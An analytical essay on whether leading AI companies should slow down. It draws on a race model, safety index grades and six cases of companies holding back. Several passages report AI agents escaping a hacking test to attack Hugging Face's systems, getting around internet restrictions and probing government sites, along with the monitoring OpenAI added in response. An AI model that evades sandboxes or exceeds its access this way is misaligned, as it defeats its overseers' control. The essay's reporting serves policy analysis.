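All these results assume that the first company to finish makes everyone else safe, perhaps by using its AI to defend against other people's. Gan calls this a substantive assumption. If the follower remains dangerous until it finishes too, the probability of catastrophe with the year's pause for safety is 94 percent instead of 29 percent.

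The pause still protects people from the leader's own models, but it doesn't stop the follower from eventually taking its models through the most dangerous levels with half the usual safety learning. Racing doesn't solve this either, since the figure for a full-speed race is 99 percent.

What the follower knows about safety then matters more than who is ahead:

| What the leader does | Follower learns half as fast | Follower learns as fast as a leader at full speed | Follower learns half as fast but also adopts half of the leader's progress |
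|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Pauses for a year for safety | 94% | 62% | 47% |

A leader that pauses and shares its safety findings could reduce the risk far more than one that keeps them to itself, but a complacent leader would have less to share.

Sharing capability research is more complicated because it can help rivals catch up. If the leader's advances spread half as fast, rivals take about 15 months to catch up instead of 12. If the leader uses the extra time to extend its pause, the risk falls from 29 to 18 percent, again assuming that the first to finish ends the danger. So a leader that wants to slow down has good reason to protect its models from theft and distillation.

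But secrecy also makes racing more attractive. In Gan's model, if three equal companies all publish every capability finding immediately, they slow to the pace that a common rule would set, because none can get ahead by working faster. Real companies publish late and keep many findings private. Published findings would also reach followers who hadn't agreed to anything.

### Are the followers really less careful?

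Gan assumed that the follower learns about safety more slowly. The best public comparison of real companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | July score | Existential safety, July |
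|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

The three companies at the frontier also have the best safety grades. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) found the same clear divide between them and the rest. The three failing companies are American, Chinese and European, so the divide isn't between countries.

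The companies' published policies support the same conclusion. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not published a safety framework, a document setting out how a company will test for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. xAI has published one, but the institute's reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and the framework doesn't link dangerous test results to decisions about release.

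This supports the worry about followers, though the grades are a rough guide. They measure practices, and nobody knows how to turn a C or an F into a probability of catastrophe. Ten of the 37 indicators cover information sharing, so a secretive company scores badly even if it is careful in private. Only four cover existential safety, the area closest to Gan's catastrophe, and no company scored above a D+ in that area.

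The leaders are also less careful than their rank suggests. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. If a leader in a race is careless too, the fast risk in the break-even rule rises, which makes slowing down easier to justify.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet. The argument is reasonable, but it is convenient for any company that wants to keep going, and every company can make it about its competitors.

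### Careful newcomers

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026), when OpenAI was well ahead. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI now have published frameworks too. Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI on most public measures and has the better safety grade. If OpenAI had raced harder in 2023 because it thought its challengers were less careful, it would have been wrong about at least one of them.

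Anthropic may be unusual among newcomers. The index grades three other companies founded since 2020, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and gave all three an F. Four companies are too few to support a rule about newcomers, but the grades give a leader some reason not to count on being succeeded by a company like Anthropic.

Moonshot, which the index doesn't grade, is a mixed case. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, but it is still far better at hacking than the previous model, which scored 33 percent. Moonshot announced the cut when it introduced the model, amid growing fear of AI-powered hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi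 model as fears grow* (2026).

A company that was indifferent to safety would have been very unlikely to give up those points. But the cut deals with misuse, and is little evidence of whether Moonshot could keep control of a much stronger model. Releasing the weights also limits what any precaution can achieve. Anyone who downloads them can train the model on the missing material, and Moonshot can't withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. State hazard, the danger from having a powerful model in use, then exists wherever someone runs a copy.

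How careful a company is can also change with its position. Meta's grade rose between the two editions of the index while xAI's fell, and neither company was leading. A follower that took the lead would get more attention from governments and the public, which might make it more careful. The company it displaced might become less careful as it tried to catch up.

### Who would take over?

If Anthropic slowed down, OpenAI or Google would probably be the first to take the lead, since they are only weeks behind on public models. Their safety grades are a little lower than Anthropic's. If that difference meant a risk of 25 percent instead of 20, a deliberate slowdown would still reduce risk overall as long as the chance of losing the lead was below 67 percent. For a complacent slowdown, the chance would have to be below 29 percent.

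A much less careful company, such as xAI or DeepSeek, would have to pass OpenAI and Google as well as the current leader. It could do that with a breakthrough of its own, but otherwise all three companies would have to slow down. If only the leader slows down, a company much like it is more likely to take the lead. The danger of a reckless successor is therefore greatest when all three slow down, which is also when slowing down delays frontier AI progress the most.

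If the whole American group slowed down, the new leader would probably be Chinese, but it is uncertain whether Chinese companies would then race ahead. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung count being overtaken by a rival as one of three dangers of a race, along with war and losing control of AI. They argue that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American race could provoke it to do so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against a rival that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a country can influence what its rival does.

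The AI Futures Project adds that American companies could speed up again if China got close. If they noticed in time, they would be much less likely to lose their lead by slowing down. The project also points out that the companies' security is currently too weak to keep a determined government from stealing their models. If they used a slowdown to improve it, they might even end up further ahead.

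Anthropic's policy promises to delay development as needed if the company has a model that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that the risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it doesn't have to wait until a less careful company has passed it. But rivals' public models are only weeks behind and their best models are hidden, so Anthropic would struggle to get the clear evidence that the promise requires.

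## What happened when leading AI companies held back?

When leading AI companies have held back, they have mostly delayed products while continuing their research. OpenAI and Anthropic also delayed some training in 2026, usually for a few weeks, because they were worried about safety. Google's decision not to release its early chatbots is the closest example of complacency, but Google kept building stronger models.

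| Episode | What the company held back | For how long | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2020–2023 | Its chatbots | About three years | Its reputation, and probably its search business |
| Anthropic, 2022–2023 | The first version of Claude | About a year | To avoid speeding up the race |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | Two months, until it released a similar model with safeguards | The model's hacking ability |
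| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Some training of its newest models | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | Its agents had escaped a test |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, testing and some use of its best models | 11 days | An agent got around its internet restrictions |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | To improve security and alignment first |

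### Google before ChatGPT

Google had a conversational model almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. It announced a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. From August 2022 it let small groups try a limited version of LaMDA, but it didn't turn either model into a product.

Google held back what customers could use, but its research continued to advance the AI frontier. In April 2022, it described PaLM, a language model about three times the size of OpenAI's GPT-3.

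Google had a good reason to protect its search engine. Search advertising earned it about $162 billion in 2022, more than half the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, and a chatbot threatened some of that income. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters in 2023 that an exchange with a chatbot probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Google would have been replacing a very profitable product with a less profitable one, as in Arrow's replacement effect.

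But protecting search can't have been the only reason for Google's caution. Google also held back Imagen, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions and posed little threat to search. It said in May 2022 that people might misuse Imagen and that the model had picked up social biases from its training data.

Google made both decisions because it feared for its reputation. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told employees in December 2022 that wrong answers would hurt Google more than they would hurt a small startup, so it had to be more careful. His concern was reasonable. Google's first advertisement for its chatbot Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and the parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

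Google's concern about safety was probably sincere, but it didn't delay the company's chatbot for long once ChatGPT came out. Google announced Bard ten weeks later and began letting the public use it six weeks after that. Chatbots can't have become much safer in that time, but people could now get one from another company, so waiting no longer protected Google's search business.

Reputation therefore seems the best single explanation for holding back, with search revenue making the decision easier. Both reasons come from having a successful business to lose, and both weakened as soon as a rival went ahead.

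Google also lost people by waiting. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on its chatbots, left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which released a chatbot before ChatGPT came out. Google later combined its two main AI laboratories to catch up. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) thinks Google should have had a head start of years because it had developed the underlying technology. He says it recovered, perhaps even taking the lead by some measures, and then fell behind again.

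### Anthropic's unreleased chatbot

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT. It said in March 2023 that it had used the model for safety research first because it didn't want to speed up progress by showing what was possible. It released Claude that month, once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed.

This was a deliberate delay by a company with almost no existing profit to protect. But it slowed only the release, and it gave the world at most about eight more months, until ChatGPT came out. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI had hurried ChatGPT out partly because its executives worried that a rival would release a chatbot first. So an unreleased model can still put pressure on rivals if they suspect it exists.

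Still, the eight months may have mattered more than the same delay would today. ChatGPT's success led Google to change course and drew a lot of money into the industry. If Claude had come out first and been as popular, the race might have begun earlier. In 2026 competitors already know what these models can do, so withholding one is less likely to keep them from trying to build their own.

A company that holds back like this can lose its lead. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes acts because circumstances leave it no choice.

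### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave the model only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. On June 9 it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. Fable 5 had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

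OpenAI had a comparable model within five months. In August it found early signs that its upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra in phases. OpenAI said that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*).

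That was faster than the trend suggested. Epoch AI had estimated in June that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws.

Project Glasswing limited who could use Mythos outside Anthropic. The delay helps with misuse because it gave defenders time to repair software before attackers had similar tools, but it doesn't help with loss of control. The restriction doesn't seem to have slowed Anthropic's research at all, and the company released three versions of Fable between June and November.

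Holding back may have influenced other companies. Siegler traces the summer's caution to Mythos. By August, he writes, Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back, and the White House was planning to vet frontier models before general release.

### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI paused some of its training in July 2026 after its agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. 凤凰网's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that more than 1,000 agents in a hacking test divided up the work on message boards and reached Hugging Face's real systems.

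OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, immediately after the attack, the company paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

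OpenAI also made lasting changes. It now monitors its most capable models throughout reinforcement learning, which adds about 20 percent to the computing power the models need to run. If the monitors flag a serious violation and employees can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the work. These rules may slow OpenAI more in the long run than a two-week pause, since they apply to every later model.

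OpenAI deliberately slowed down while Anthropic was ahead in the main public ranking. OpenAI's fear of losing control of its models, and its embarrassment at having just done so, explain the pause better than any feeling of security.

### Where did the chips go?

On August 7, after the early signs of Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI restricted work on the model to its most secure research environments. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published on September 6, reports that the share of the company's chips going to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent in the week after the restriction. Other models received 17.2 percent more, which made up for about 85 percent of the reduction.

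These percentages imply that the total fell by about 2 percent. Suppose Astra-class models started with 100 chips. They lost 59, and other models gained 85 percent of that, or about 50. That gain was a 17.2 percent increase, so the other models must have started with about 293. The total therefore fell from 393 to 384.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* cites the figures as evidence that the computing power was redirected rather than left idle. OpenAI says much the same, and thinks discussions about slowing AI should consider where the restricted chips will go. Gan assumes that a complacent leader would give its spare chips to customers, but OpenAI gave most of its spare chips to other research.

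The restrictions may still have had some effect. The figures cover only one week and only the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analyzed. Work on a weaker model may also advance the frontier less than the same amount of work on Astra. And most of the Astra-class work between July 20 and August 6 tested safety and security improvements, so some of the chips that moved had been used for safety work.

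OpenAI says the new security standards were very costly and delayed its frontier research. Even so, experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, and Astra came out less than four weeks after the August restrictions. The delay to the frontier was probably a matter of weeks.

### The call to slow down and the second pause

On September 12 Amodei published the first of his essays on pacing the frontier. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, lists its three steps:

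1. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to bring authoritarian ones into the effort.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. The second step was harder. 凤凰网 reports that companies feared regulators would treat a safety agreement as illegal collusion, and that Amodei wanted a narrow antitrust exemption.

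Investors didn't welcome the idea. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, AI stocks fell that week, and Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market listing.

About a week after the essay, OpenAI stopped again because of another escape. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent in training had got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) explains that the security improvements OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough.

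OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it expected to have to pause again (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). Training restarted on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

OpenAI stayed near the front despite both pauses, and was still second in the main public ranking in mid-November. Google's run of autumn releases must have been well under way before OpenAI's second pause, so it is poor evidence that Google sped up to take advantage.

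President Trump had little interest in making the slowdown official. Condon quotes him saying the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes" while it was ahead of China.

### Anthropic delays its next model

Of the training delays, only Anthropic's didn't follow an accident. Amodei announced in his second essay, published on November 30, that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from vast amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the reasons for the delay, which were to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

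Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about twice as long as OpenAI's public models took to catch up in November. But the delay affects pretraining, and Anthropic can still improve the models it has already pretrained. It could also use the idle chips for other capability research, much as OpenAI did in August.

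The timing made the delay somewhat easier, because Anthropic had just strengthened its position by releasing Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. But OpenAI and Google responded with strong models of their own within ten days, so Anthropic's position was not secure.

InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports other changes that may last longer. Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees from capability teams to alignment, security and monitoring, and plans to move more than 100 others. Those employees can speed up safety research, which waiting alone might not do. Anthropic also withheld some new models from the public while it improved the filters against misuse, and limited internal use of another.

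### The 14-day wait

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as a first step toward preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Safety research is exempt, so Anthropic can use a new model for that as soon as it has confirmed that the model is safe.

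Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, with one version in between, which is about one new version every 76 days. At that rate, a 14-day wait keeps the newest model out of capability research for almost a fifth of the time before the next one arrives. A 60-day wait would keep it out for about four-fifths of that time, and a 90-day wait for all of it.

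During the 14-day wait, researchers can still use the previous model, so Anthropic forgoes only the new model's improvements over it. The wait may be more useful for studying the new model before relying on it than for slowing research down.

### Does the plan protect the companies already ahead?

Critics called Amodei's plan a way to protect the leading companies. InfoQ quotes David Sacks, formerly in charge of AI policy at the White House, accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to suit itself. Amodei had written that the rules would fall entirely or mostly on frontier companies. But according to Sacks, the sample bill Anthropic gave Congress covered any model trained with 10²⁵ computing operations, about a hundredth of what today's frontier models use. The bill also counted later training toward that total, so a startup that adapted an open-weight model of that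 size might have to pay for audits and resident evaluators.

This is a fair criticism of the bill if Sacks describes it correctly. A higher threshold would exempt small companies and still cover every company at the frontier. The criticism is weaker when applied to the six-week delay, which Anthropic imposed only on itself and which could help its rivals.

Even if the rules kept newcomers out, the three leading companies could afford to comply and would still be racing each other.

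Siegler also mentions less flattering explanations for the summer's pauses. The companies may have wanted to control their spending before going public, or may have run short of computing power. He also thinks they may be frightened by what they are seeing. These motives can coexist, and a company that is short of chips gives up less by pausing a risky run.

Amodei says that by leading, Anthropic can persuade other companies to copy its safety practices, which he calls a race to the top. He accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field, and that the strategy would still partly work if Anthropic were behind. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic therefore shouldn't race for the lead, since it could set an example from second place. If he is right, Anthropic could slow down for longer than six weeks and still influence other companies. But it would have less influence in second place, and nobody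 knows how much less.

OpenAI replied to Amodei's second essay within hours, when Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed two principles for the whole industry. The first would cap AI's abilities relative to people's, and the cap could rise as safety improved. The second would require developers to prove they had adequate safeguards before passing each new level. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, as a common measure. A shared measure would help companies tell whether a rival had stopped at an agreed level.

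### How much can six cases show?

No company in these six cases slowed its capability research out of complacency. Google's delay was partly due to its comfortable business, but its research continued. The other five cases were deliberate. We can't estimate from these cases how much less research a secure leader would do, because no company was both secure for long and cut its research.

Complacent slowdowns would also be harder to find than pauses for safety, because a company has no reason to announce that it has become complacent. A company that pauses for safety has good reason to say so, especially if it wants others to follow or has just had a public accident. We know about Google's delay mainly because ChatGPT made it look like a mistake.

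Some companies may be quietly easing off. Siegler notes that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon said in 2026 that they were comfortable with others leading at the frontier. Their position resembles that of followers who give up in economic models of a race, but Microsoft and Amazon are large investors in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and they still have teams building their own models.

The cases show that a company can pause for a week or two in a close race without dropping out of it. They can't show what would happen after a year-long pause, which would give rivals time to train new models and customers time to leave. It also isn't clear yet how rivals will respond to Anthropic's delay, since any models they start training during it will probably come out in 2027.
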